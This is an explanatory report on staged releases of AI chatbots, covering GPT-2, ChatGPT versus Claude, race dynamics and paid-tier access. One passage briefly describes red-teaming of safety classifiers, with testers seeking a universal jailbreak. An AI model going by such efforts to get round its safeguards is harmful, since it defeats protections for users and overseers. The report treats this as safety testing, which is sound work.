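# Releasing frontier chatbots in stages: broad public launches and launches to expert users first

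## What does it mean to release a chatbot in stages?

Staged release means making an AI model available in steps. Each step adds users, abilities or uses, and the time between steps lets the developer find and fix problems.

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a product built around a model, a program that has learned to answer people from large amounts of text. When a company finishes training a new model, it has to decide who uses it first. In a broad launch, it opens the model to the general public at once, usually including people who do not pay. In a narrow launch, it begins with a limited group, chosen by skill, price, invitation or vetting. OpenAI launched ChatGPT broadly in 2022. Anthropic, which makes Claude, launched Claude Mythos Preview narrowly in April 2026, giving it only to some cyber defenders and makers of critical software. A single release can include both, starting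 with a few organisations and ending with everyone.

### What a developer can stage

A developer can stage a release by varying who has access, how capable a version they get, which safeguards apply, which product the model runs on, and how much each person can use it.

Access is the most familiar of these. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, only for enterprise customers on its cybersecurity platform, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. A day later OpenAI began releasing it to business customers and to subscribers on the $100 and $200 monthly plans, according to Hall (2026), *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*.

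A developer can stage capability by releasing a weaker version of the model before the full one, or by switching off some features at first, such as fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further on their own data.

Safeguards limit misuse or unwanted behaviour through trained refusals, monitoring, account rules and classifiers. A classifier is a program that flags requests, answers or reasoning likely to be harmful. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names, with different safeguards. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. When its classifiers detected a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competitor, an older model answered instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Claude Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyber defenders and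 infrastructure providers.

Anthropic had first red-teamed the classifiers, meaning that testers deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. Outside testers working for rewards spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round the safeguards in all cases. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic published fuller results in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities, risks and test results.

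The two-name launch fits the argument in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) that safeguards are an attribute of the whole system people use, since a model alone lacks the context needed to judge misuse. On that view, knowing that a model has been released means little without knowing which safeguards came with it. One version can also become generally available, meaning that any customer in a supported country can use it or buy access to it, while the other does not. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) described Fable 5.1 as generally available and Mythos 5.1 as limited to vetted partners in the pair's September update.

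The choice of product shapes what people do with a model. A coding tool lets the model change files and run programs, while a plain chat window mostly returns text. Parvez (2026), in *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*, directed readers to three separate places, Chat, Work and the coding tool Codex. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the next version for ChatGPT Work, Codex and the company's API (application programming interface), which lets software developers send requests to a model from their own programs.

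A company can also stage a release by limiting how much customers can use the model. Anthropic made Fable 5 fully available at once to API customers and to companies that pay by consumption. It planned to include the model in subscriptions for two weeks, then charge subscribers extra credits until it had enough computing capacity to include it again. Instead, access stopped and resumed, and Anthropic extended the two-week period several times. Sood (2026) reported in *Claude is ending the Fable 5 access chaos once and for all* that by 20 July, the more expensive Max and Team Premium plans included Fable 5 at about half the usual limits, while customers on the cheaper plans paid with credits, with $100 of them free.

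Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from the public because of misuse, but it rationed Fable 5 among subscribers because it expected more demand than its computers could serve. The purpose of rationing is to share out computing power, though it is easy to mistake for caution and may also give a company longer to notice faults.

A stage also differs from an A/B test, in which a developer gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how the groups behave. The first users in a staged release are almost never a random sample, so what a developer learns from them may not apply to later users.

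### The ladder of audiences

Developers tend to widen access in roughly the order below, though few launches touch every rung.

| Audience | How they get in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | By working for the developer | Anthropic's protein designers, using Mythos 5 on drug design |
| Invited testers | By invitation | The payments company Stripe, which tried Fable 5 early |
| Vetted organisations | By passing a check of identity and purpose | Cyber defenders in Anthropic's Project Glasswing, using Mythos 5 |
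| Top-priced subscribers | By buying the dearest plan | ChatGPT Pro customers at $100 or $200 a month, using GPT-6 Astra |
| Developers using the API | By opening an account and paying per use | Buyers of Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens (short pieces of text) read and $50 per million written |
| Other paying users | By buying a cheaper plan | Claude Pro subscribers, spending credits on Fable 5 |
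| Free users | By signing up | The first users of ChatGPT in 2022 |
| People who meet the model inside a product they already have | By doing nothing | Someone who reads an AI-written summary above search results |

Companies move through these stages at very different speeds. Fable 5 reached API developers and every paying tier on the same day, while GPT-6 Astra went through the later stages one at a time. People who receive a model in the last stage never chose to try a new one and may not know they are using it.

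"Expert users" could mean power users, high-paying users or vetted users, who are not necessarily the same people. A power user uses chatbots heavily and skilfully, often for coding or other professional work. A student who builds software with a chatbot every evening on a free account is a power user, but pays nothing and hasn't had their identity checked. High-paying users are those on the most expensive plans, including an executive who uses a $200 subscription bought by their employer to tidy up emails. A vetted user is a person or organisation whose identity and purpose the developer has checked before giving access. A virologist could pass that check and still be a beginner with chatbots.

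Price is a poor substitute for vetting, since a criminal with $200 can buy the top plan as easily as anyone else. Anthropic therefore has security teams and life scientists apply through separate verification programmes to use the riskier abilities of its current models, as its *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains. OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its models with strong hacking skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Vetting does not ensure skilled feedback, so a company that wants such feedback has to select users for their skill.

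### GPT-2 and the origin of the term

The practice got its name from the release of GPT-2, a text generator rather than a chatbot, which OpenAI had trained on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model, the training data and the training code, and publish only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. OpenAI knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, but it hoped to limit how many organisations did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the implications of such systems.

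In its February announcement, OpenAI called its decision an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months, but gave no schedule of steps. OpenAI introduced the phrase "staged release" in a May update, defining it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The stated purpose was to let people assess the models, discuss their implications and evaluate the effects after each stage.

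OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion on 5 November. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) reported the final release. The earliest announcements gave slightly lower counts for the three smaller models. Before the May release, OpenAI considered, among other things, how easily each size produced coherent text, how soon others would replicate it, what uses had already appeared and how much demand there was for good ones. It judged the May model riskier than the first but much less risky than the full one, and thought many others could already train something similar.

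Between steps, OpenAI let selected partners work with the larger models under agreement. Its August review listed four: Cornell University on disinformation, the Middlebury Institute on use by extremists, the University of Oregon on bias, and the University of Texas at Austin on detecting machine-written text. The Cornell researchers found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. A person had picked the better GPT-2 samples to imitate a propagandist, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

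OpenAI estimated that a usable detector of AI-written text would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time, but the methods available then had accuracy in the low to mid 90s, in percent. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of human writing would mislabel 50,000 of every million human-written texts.

People disagreed from the start about whether OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was warranted, and some dismissed it as a publicity stunt. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that by August OpenAI had found no attempts at malicious use and several helpful uses, such as code completion and grammar help. Vanya Cohen, a recent graduate who had recreated an open version of GPT-2, argued that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication, because large language models were the best tools for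 detecting text that such models had written. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, thought a staged release was of little use for a model so easy to copy but might be valuable as a precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended it for much the same reason, saying that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research and that somebody had to create them.

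Huyen's view seems the closest to the evidence. By August, more than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, so any protection was going to be short. The absence of known misuse is hard to interpret, because the smaller models may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or misuse may have gone undetected. Some of the most useful research concerned the full-size model, which partners could study regardless of which versions were public. The slow public schedule mainly added time and a chance to watch how people used the smaller versions.

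### From sizes of model to groups of people

GPT-2 was released one model size at a time, and anyone could download each version. Developers later began keeping their strongest models on their own servers, where they could decide whether to give each customer access.

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, captured the change partway through. The paper arranges release options on a scale of six levels, drawn from systems that developers had announced between 2018 and 2022:

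- fully closed, where outsiders cannot use the system and may not know that it exists
- gradual or staged release
- hosted access, where people use the model through a simple interface on the developer's servers
- access through the cloud or an API, which allows more research and still lets the developer track use
- downloadable, where people can run the model themselves
- fully open, with training data and code included

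Moving toward the open end of the scale makes outside research and auditing easier but misuse harder to control. Staged release is a slightly odd level to include, because it describes a move from one state to another, while each of the other five levels describes a single state. In Solaiman's own example of staged release, Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, began with hosted access in 2022 and planned to release the downloadable model later, but somebody leaked it after 12 days.

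Solaiman also distinguishes the technical means of access from gating, which means choosing which groups of people get access. A developer can gate a hosted model, an API or even a download. Most people now mean gating when they speak of a staged launch. It works best on the developer's own servers, where the company can revoke access, but people outside the chosen group can get in under any arrangement, because users share passwords and screens. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) still starts from Solaiman's scale and proposes that regulators, rather than developers, sort users into tiers by purpose: learning, exploration and frontier work.

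The newer usage is looser than the old one. *Staged release*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says the term has no precise definition for models available only through an API. It generally means starting with a weaker version, fewer users or missing features, and using that period to notice and fix problems. The post doubts that this matters much, because new models rarely went far beyond old ones and a company that tests well before launch and monitors well afterwards gains little from going slowly. It makes an exception for a time when modest advances could enable catastrophic misuse. The claim about new models is less convincing now. In tests that Axios reported in June 2026, Mythos needed 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. The claim about testing and monitoring is still a challenge, since nobody can say how much staging adds without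 knowing how well a company does both.

Releasing a chatbot in stages presumes that the developer can still change its mind. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) points out that once a model's weights (the file of its parameters) are public, through release or theft, the developer can no longer withdraw the model. It describes a cautious order in which API access comes first and the weights follow only if the developer is confident that the systemic risk is minimal. An engineer interviewed for *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) also put the weights last. Each of GPT-2's four release steps made weights public, so none could be reversed. Anthropic, by contrast, suspended Fable 5 for every customer within weeks of launch and later restored access.

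## Why did OpenAI open ChatGPT to everyone while Anthropic held Claude back?

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each had an unreleased chatbot. OpenAI put ChatGPT online for free on 30 November, while Anthropic kept Claude inside the company for testing. Both companies said they had safety in mind, but they disagreed about whether releasing a chatbot makes the stronger systems that follow it safer or more dangerous.

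### The two decisions

Anthropic was then a startup of roughly 50 people. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research rather than deploy it, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that by the summer Dario Amodei, the chief executive, thought Claude was far more powerful than anything he had seen before. He knew that releasing it could make the company famous and rich, but he worried about the consequences and decided to keep testing. Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023.

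OpenAI moved faster than Anthropic. In mid-November 2022 an executive told staff to release a free chatbot within two weeks. The order confused some of them because they had spent the year preparing GPT-4, a much stronger model due in early 2023. Kevin Roose's *New York Times* column, reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023), attributes two reasons to people who knew the company's workings. Some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot before GPT-4 was ready, and they thought an older model could gather feedback for improving the new one. Staff updated an unreleased chatbot built on an improved GPT-3 and launched it 13 days after the order.

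Few people at OpenAI expected much from ChatGPT. Meta's chatbot BlenderBot had flopped a few months earlier, and Meta had withdrawn another model, Galactica, after three days. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, quoted in Willison (2023), described a betting pool among employees on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days. OpenAI had called the launch a "low-key research preview", meaning an unfinished release intended to help it learn from use, and many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice it. Two months later ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and kept running out of computing power.

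The best guess in the pool for how many people would use ChatGPT was too low by at least a factor of ten. A company that opens a product to everyone can't control how many people use it at first.

Still, the launch was more cautious than it looks, because OpenAI gave the public an older model and kept the more capable GPT-4 back for further testing. Other companies also held chatbots back. The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now* noted that the AI lab DeepMind had decided against releasing its chatbot, Sparrow, and that Google was letting people try LaMDA only in a test environment.

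### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT the latest step in its "iterative deployment", the company's name for releasing successive systems to the public so that it and society learn from real use. Put together from several of its statements, the argument runs like this:

1. Laboratory tests cannot foresee all the ways in which people will use and abuse a model.
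2. Society needs time to adapt to AI, and people adapt by meeting it in practice.
3. A developer can correct the errors of a small step, but perhaps not those of a single large one.
4. So a developer should release each system as it comes, watch what happens, fix what goes wrong, and carry the lessons into the next.

The idea grew out of GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through its API in 2020. OpenAI argued that hosting the model was safer than publishing it because the company could widen access over time and respond to misuse. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), with the policy researcher Miles Brundage as first author, developed this approach into a method eight months before ChatGPT. The method began with risk analysis and a small group of users, then moved to pilots of new uses, and included monitoring and retrospective reviews.

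OpenAI stated the second and third premises most clearly in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023. The company uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It argued that a gradual transition to such systems would give people and governments time to understand them and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low. It wanted to avoid situations in which the world had "one shot to get it right".

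OpenAI has kept to iterative deployment since. Its 2025 document *How we think about safety and alignment* describes AGI as one point in a series of ever more useful systems and concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". Ziad Reslan, a member of OpenAI's product policy staff, defended the approach on the *Scaling Laws* podcast in January 2026 (Frazier and Reslan, 2026). The company's safety page, as archived by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents, calls iterative deployment a key part of its safety strategy.

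### How well the premises hold up

OpenAI has good evidence that it learns things from real use that it does not learn from tests. Before it opened GPT-3 to outside developers, it worried most about disinformation. It then caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had also limited the length of the texts GPT-3 could write, because earlier propaganda campaigns had relied on long articles written by people. A pilot study showed that the limits had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts boosting misleading content were the greater danger.

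But those lessons came from a service that began as a private beta and kept a waiting list for well over a year. They support releasing a model to some real users, but not necessarily releasing it free to everyone. OpenAI's method in March 2022 included starting with a small user base. InstructGPT, the sibling model whose training methods ChatGPT mostly reused, had started that way, but anyone could try ChatGPT from the first day.

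The premise also leaves out the harm that learning from a release can cause. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, writes in *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* that nobody has a scientific duty to run an experiment that is likely to kill everyone. That was not a realistic worry with ChatGPT in 2022, whose typical failures were confident wrong answers and biased ones. The objection gets stronger as models become more capable, because the first real-world evidence of a dangerous ability may be the harm it causes.

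The record on adaptation is mixed. ChatGPT made people pay attention. Schools rewrote their rules (New York City's banned it), and by July 2023 Amodei, whose company had held Claude back, was warning US senators about the dangers of advanced AI. But OpenAI's premise that early releases give people more time to prepare depends on later models arriving on a fixed timetable. If a launch also makes rivals hurry, it brings the next model forward as well as giving people earlier notice of it, and they may end up with less time than before. *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists "accelerating an unsafe race" among the things that could make OpenAI change its plans for deployment, but it names no sign that would show when to do so.

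MIRI also replies that progress can be continuous and still fast. OpenAI expects the effects of AGI to begin within a few years and to make the world more different from today's than today's is from the world of the 1500s. A change that large could happen without any sudden jump and still be too fast for any school or parliament to keep up with.

Whether gradual releases keep errors correctable depends on how much changes between them. In *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI's future systems would change so little from one release to the next.

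Whether a company can undo the effects of a launch also depends on what went wrong. A company that hosts its own model can cut off a bad user. OpenAI (2024), for example, describes working with Microsoft to disrupt the operations of state-backed hackers, which it could not have done if the hackers had been running the models on their own machines. OpenAI could also have switched ChatGPT off in December 2022, but every competitor would still have known how many people wanted a chatbot.

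### The quarrel over GPT-2

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI reinterpreted its slow release of GPT-2 in 2019 as "outsized caution" from a time when it expected AGI to arrive in one sudden leap. It described iterative deployment as what it had learned since.

Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, objected publicly. He had taken part in the discussions about GPT-2, and he said that nobody had based the decision on a sudden leap. He described the model's step-by-step release as an early case of iterative deployment. His greater worry was that if OpenAI remembers GPT-2 as a false alarm, people with concerns will have to produce overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, or the company will "just keep shipping". MIRI made a similar complaint in its reply, arguing that a company building something it does not know how to control should have to show that it is safe.

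Brundage's account of the history is the stronger one. He was defending his own work, but OpenAI described the episode much as he does in a comment to a US government agency in March 2024, a year before the dispute. It called the episode an experiment that gave the company the confidence to publish the whole model. That account does not depend on a sudden leap. OpenAI can fairly say that the harm it feared did not appear, but that does not make the caution a mistake, because a precaution can be justified even if the harm never occurs.

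The burden of proof determines what happens when evidence is thin, as it nearly always is for a new model. OpenAI has left itself room to withhold or restrict models. Its 2024 comment said it would not deploy a model rated "High" or "Critical" risk unless safeguards reduced the risk to "Medium". Its 2025 statement allows for releasing some future models only to trusted users or in constrained settings. But Nolan pointed out that the statement never mentioned staged deployment, and Trager thought OpenAI had not shown that its new standards were better than the old ones.

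### Anthropic's argument for waiting

Amodei said on a podcast in February 2026, as reported by NDTV, that Anthropic held Claude back because it worried a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. The reasoning was that rivals who saw a much better chatbot would learn what was possible and what it was worth, and would hurry to catch up. They would then cut back on testing, which is the slowest part of a launch and the part that customers see least.

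*Core views on AI safety* warned that competitive races could lead companies or nations to deploy untrustworthy systems. It also explained that Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. On this view, a release adds much to the race only if the model is far better than those the public can already use.

Anthropic builds frontier models because it believes it cannot study the safety of advanced AI on weak ones. But critics told Perrigo that building them raises competitive pressure whether or not the company releases them. Anthropic's own standard also became harder to meet as its models improved. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, by some measures the most capable system then open to the public.

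Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that he suspected holding Claude back in 2022 "was the right thing to do", though he added that it was "not totally clear-cut". Two years later he called the decision "very commercially expensive".

### A prisoner's dilemma between two companies

Amodei also compared the decision to the prisoner's dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two prisoners each choose whether to betray the other or stay silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but if both betray, they are both worse off than if both had stayed silent.

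The same structure can arise when two companies have each finished a chatbot and must decide whether to launch now or wait. The invented numbers in this table represent everything a company cares about, including revenue and the benefit of an industry that takes time to work on safety.

| | B waits | B launches |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A launches | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

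If B waits, A gets 5 points by launching and 3 by waiting. If B launches, A gets 1 by launching and 0 by waiting. So A launches, whatever it expects B to do. B reasons the same way, and each company ends up with 1 point when it could have had 3 if both had waited.

The dilemma exists only if two launches are worse for both companies than two delays, and OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about whether they are. If deployment aids safety, as OpenAI holds, two launches might be worth 4 points to each company. Launching would still be the best choice for each, and two launches would now be the best result for both, so there would be no dilemma. OpenAI came close to saying this in its 2025 statement, when it called ChatGPT a Rorschach test that people judged a setback or a chance to learn, depending on how they expected AI to progress.

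The table also predicts that Anthropic would have launched in the summer of 2022, but it didn't. Suppose that A doesn't want to start a race, and loses 3 points if it launches while B is still waiting. Launching first is now worth 2 to A, less than the 3 it gets by waiting. Once B has launched, the race has already started, so A does better by launching too. This is a fair description of what Anthropic did. Amodei recalled that after ChatGPT, the company thought "the arms race has kicked off" and it could now release its own model. Anthropic's reluctance to start a race changed who launched first, but both companies still launched, which gives each of them 1 point in the table.

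### What would change the result

Companies may do better by waiting if they face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose both wait until one launches, and then both launch in every later round. Let *p* be the chance that another round follows. If both keep waiting, each can expect 3/(1 − *p*) points in total. A company that launches now gets 5 points immediately and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Waiting is at least as good when *p* is 0.5 or more. With *p* at 0.8, waiting brings 15 points and launching brings 9. With *p* at 0.3, waiting brings about 4.3 and launching about 5.4.

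AI companies do compete repeatedly, since each new generation of models is another round. But a company that believes the next launch will settle the market for good acts as if it expects no further rounds, with *p* close to zero. Cooperation also requires each company to see what the others are doing, and outsiders can't tell a company that is holding back a finished model from one that has nothing to launch. Cooperation is harder still with more than two companies, because a single defector ends it for everyone.

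A shared rule works more directly. If a regulator takes 3 points from any company that launches before meeting a safety standard, launching is worth 2 instead of 5 against a rival that waits, and −2 instead of 1 against a rival that launches. Waiting is then the better choice in both cases, as it would be with any penalty above 2 points.

By 2026 many people inside the companies wanted something of this kind. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, both signed it. The statement did not call for a slowdown itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described two obstacles to slowing down: about 40% of the US stock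 market is tied to hopes for AI, and American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. In the table's terms, if a rule binds only some of the players, the others can still collect the 5 points.

Customers could push companies to be careful, as a regulator would, by paying more to those that are. "We will show in business that a safer technology makes more money," Jack Clark, who had moved from OpenAI to co-found Anthropic, told Perrigo. OpenAI had already seen some support for the idea. It reported in a 2022 post that developers overwhelmingly preferred InstructGPT, which it had trained to follow users' intentions as part of its safety research, to the original GPT-3. But it also warned that safety and profit would sometimes conflict, because more powerful systems often take longer to test. Customers may not reward a company for delaying a launch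 to do that testing. They can tell when a chatbot follows instructions, but few would know if its maker had spent an extra three months testing it.

A delay may persuade people who would doubt a promise. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signals" for statements or actions that leave the sender worse off if it backs down, and its case studies include the release of language models. Many people who worry about AI safety saw Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude as proof that the company meant what it said. A reputation for caution can also help a company commercially, and an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets Anthropic's later safety proposals as part of a narrative that strengthens its market position.

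Suppose customers reward caution only by contrast, so that a company gets 2 extra points for waiting while its rival launches. Each company would then do better to wait if its rival launches (2 points versus 1) and to launch if its rival waits (5 versus 3). The stable result is that one company launches and the other waits, because neither would gain by switching. Rewards of this kind would encourage one company to be careful without slowing the other.

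### Did holding Claude back delay anything?

Amodei estimates that "probably the world gained a few months" from the delay. ChatGPT appeared about three months after he decided to hold Claude back, and roughly half a year after Anthropic had trained the first Claude. The delay could not have lasted much longer, since OpenAI was already planning to release GPT-4 and a few chatbots that used it in early 2023.

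Holding Claude back delayed the race by even those few months only if releasing it would have started the race, and nobody can know whether it would have. Claude might have failed to catch on, as BlenderBot did. OpenAI's employees could study their own chatbot and still underestimated its appeal tenfold, so forecasts of whether an unknown startup's chatbot would have caught on deserve little trust. The value of the delay also depends on how people used it. Anthropic did safety research on Claude, but there is little sign that other companies, which did not know a race was coming, prepared for one.

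Google's response to ChatGPT is much better documented, and it supports Anthropic's fear about how a launch affects rivals. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation, drew on internal documents and on 18 current and former workers. They described Google as wary of putting chatbots into its main products until ChatGPT came out. In December 2022 Google's leaders declared a "code red" and decided that the public might forgive faults in products labelled as experiments.

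That month Jen Gennai, Google's head of AI governance, told the team reviewing new products that some compromises might be necessary. Products would still need a full score on child safety, but 80 or 85% on fairness might be enough for a launch. Employees who tested the new chatbot, Bard, found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash and that some of its answers on scuba diving could kill. In February one employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it, in a message that nearly 7,000 people viewed. In March Gennai overruled a risk evaluation that had found Bard was not ready, according to people familiar with the matter, and Google opened the chatbot to the public soon afterwards.

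Gennai disputed part of this. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards. Some employees thought Google had tested enough and that Bard was safer than its competitors. The account also relies on workers who were unhappy with the company, several of whom had left. But neither Gennai's reply nor these employees' view contradicts the fact that the bar for fairness was lowered within weeks after a rival's launch.

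Anthropic seems to have been right about how a race starts but unable to prevent one by holding Claude back, because any of several other companies could start one by launching a chatbot of its own.

Some commentators speculate that holding Claude back did not keep even OpenAI from speeding up, because word of Claude reached the company and spurred it to build ChatGPT. One person who proposed this in an online discussion put the chance at only about 30%. Roose did report that OpenAI's executives feared a rival's chatbot, but the sources he cited did not name Anthropic, and Google and Meta were both working on chatbots at the time. If the guess were right, a company would have to keep a model secret, as well as unreleased, to avoid hurrying its competitors.

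Anthropic's losses from holding Claude back are easier to see than the benefit to anyone else, though they were narrower than they first appeared. Perrigo judged that the decision had probably cost the company billions of dollars. Anthropic still remained among the leading developers, and shortly before ChatGPT's third anniversary in November 2025, Quartz's *ChatGPT changed the world* observed that the lead in AI had changed many times. In 2026, Amodei said he thought Anthropic had probably given up first place in the consumer market by waiting.

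## Why do paying and professional users often get new models first?

Developers give paying and professional users a new model first for four main reasons. They may lack the computing capacity to serve everyone, want the revenue, expect better feedback from skilled users, or want fewer people exposed if something goes wrong. Most launches mix these reasons, and companies rarely say how much each one mattered. The access rules are often a better guide to a company's reasons than the announcement, because they show who can use the model, how much they can use it, and what they must prove to get access.

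### What each reason predicts

| Reason | What a developer would do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce computing capacity | Cap use or charge by use, offer other people a lighter model, and widen access as computers become available, without checking who anyone is | Giving the first users unlimited use |
| Revenue | Tie the model to expensive plans, advertise it as a benefit of paying, and keep it there after capacity grows | Opening the same model to everyone, free, within days |
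| Better feedback | Choose users for their skill or the variety of their work, ask what went wrong, and change the product before letting more people in | Choosing by price alone, or widening access too soon to have learned anything |
| Limiting harm | Check identity and purpose, block risky abilities, and let the next group in only after a safety test | Admitting anyone who pays |

Capacity and revenue are the hardest reasons to separate, because charging more is an obvious way to ration something scarce. Subscriptions complicate this further because the price is fixed while the developer's costs rise with use. Suppose a plan costs $200 a month and each long task costs the developer $2 to run. The developer makes $100 on a subscriber who runs 50 tasks and loses $100 on one who runs 150. If a customer instead pays $3 per task, the developer makes $1 on every task. So a developer short of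 computers will welcome customers who pay by use and put limits on subscribers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

Once a developer has more computers, it will let more people use the model if it was only short of capacity. If it wanted revenue, it will keep the model on the expensive plans, because exclusive access gives customers a reason to pay for them.

Starting with a small group can help a developer get useful feedback and limit misuse, but each aim would lead it to turn away different people. A developer looking for feedback would prefer a gifted programmer who won't give a name to a hospital's security officer who has never tried a chatbot. If its main worry were misuse, it would choose the security officer.

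### How the companies explain it

Anthropic has talked openly about putting professional users ahead of consumers. In March 2025 Mike Krieger, then its chief product officer, told The Verge in *Anthropic's plan to win the AI race* that "the critical path isn't through mass-market consumer adoption right now". He wanted Anthropic to train the best models, sell them through its API, and build agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, for particular kinds of work. The first of these agents, the coding tool Claude Code, had 100,000 users within a week.

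Krieger was explaining which market Anthropic built for, so his remark is evidence about revenue and strategy more than about safety. He hoped Claude would reach as many people as possible and did not say that consumers should wait for new models. But a company that builds mainly for people at work will tend to show them its models' new abilities first.

A demanding customer can push a developer to improve its models faster. Amazon, for example, wanted a Claude model for the new version of its voice assistant, Alexa, which has to answer quickly. In the same interview, Krieger said the work fit "probably a year's worth of optimization" into three to six months, and that some of the improvements went into the models everyone uses. Amazon was also a big investor in Anthropic, so an ordinary subscriber would be unlikely to have as much influence.

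Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, gave the clearest version of the feedback argument in January 2026. *Anthropic's head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic planned to develop strong coding abilities and test them with technical customers before offering them to other people. Cowork, which Anthropic launched that month, followed this plan. It is in effect an easier version of Claude Code for people who don't program, and it can work with files and control a browser.

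Cherny's plan was to start with experts, but people with no programming background were already using Claude Code to book theatre tickets, file taxes and monitor tomato plants. Anthropic built Cowork after users pointed out that the coding tool was a general-purpose agent, so some of the most valuable feedback came from people outside the intended group. The earlier testing also left some problems unsolved, and Anthropic had recently added protection against deletion because a user had accidentally removed files.

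Cherny was also frank about money, saying that "we're an enterprise AI company" although it also built consumer products. By May, Anthropic was trying harder to attract consumers. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Is Making Claude Chatbot More Appealing to Consumers* (2026) reported that since late 2025 the company had assigned employees to improve Claude's answers about health, travel and recipes. Krieger, who by then co-led its experimental products team, said the company was working on the chatbot's quality, polish and performance, including how quickly someone could ask a question after opening the mobile app. Software engineers can test whether an agent edits files correctly, but they are a less obvious choice for testing answers about recipes.

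OpenAI has more often pointed to a shortage of computing power. After the GPT-5 launch in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that this was why "we have better models, and we just can't offer them", according to BitDegree, citing The Verge. The limits on several of OpenAI's launches fit this explanation well, though it is also convenient for the company because it suggests that demand is high and that better products exist.

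### Launches to top-tier subscribers in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic began several launches of 2025 with their most expensive subscriptions, for noticeably different reasons.

The clearest example of limited capacity is OpenAI's deep research, an agent that spends up to half an hour searching the web and then writes a report. OpenAI released it on 2 February to subscribers on the $200 Pro plan, with a limit of 100 queries a month, and explained that the agent needed a lot of computing power. On 25 February it added Plus subscribers, who pay $20, with 10 queries a month. Free users got five a month on 24 April, using a lighter version that cost less to run. At no step did users have to verify their identity or purpose. OpenAI also published a system card for deep research the day it added Plus subscribers, so it was doing safety work while it limited access.

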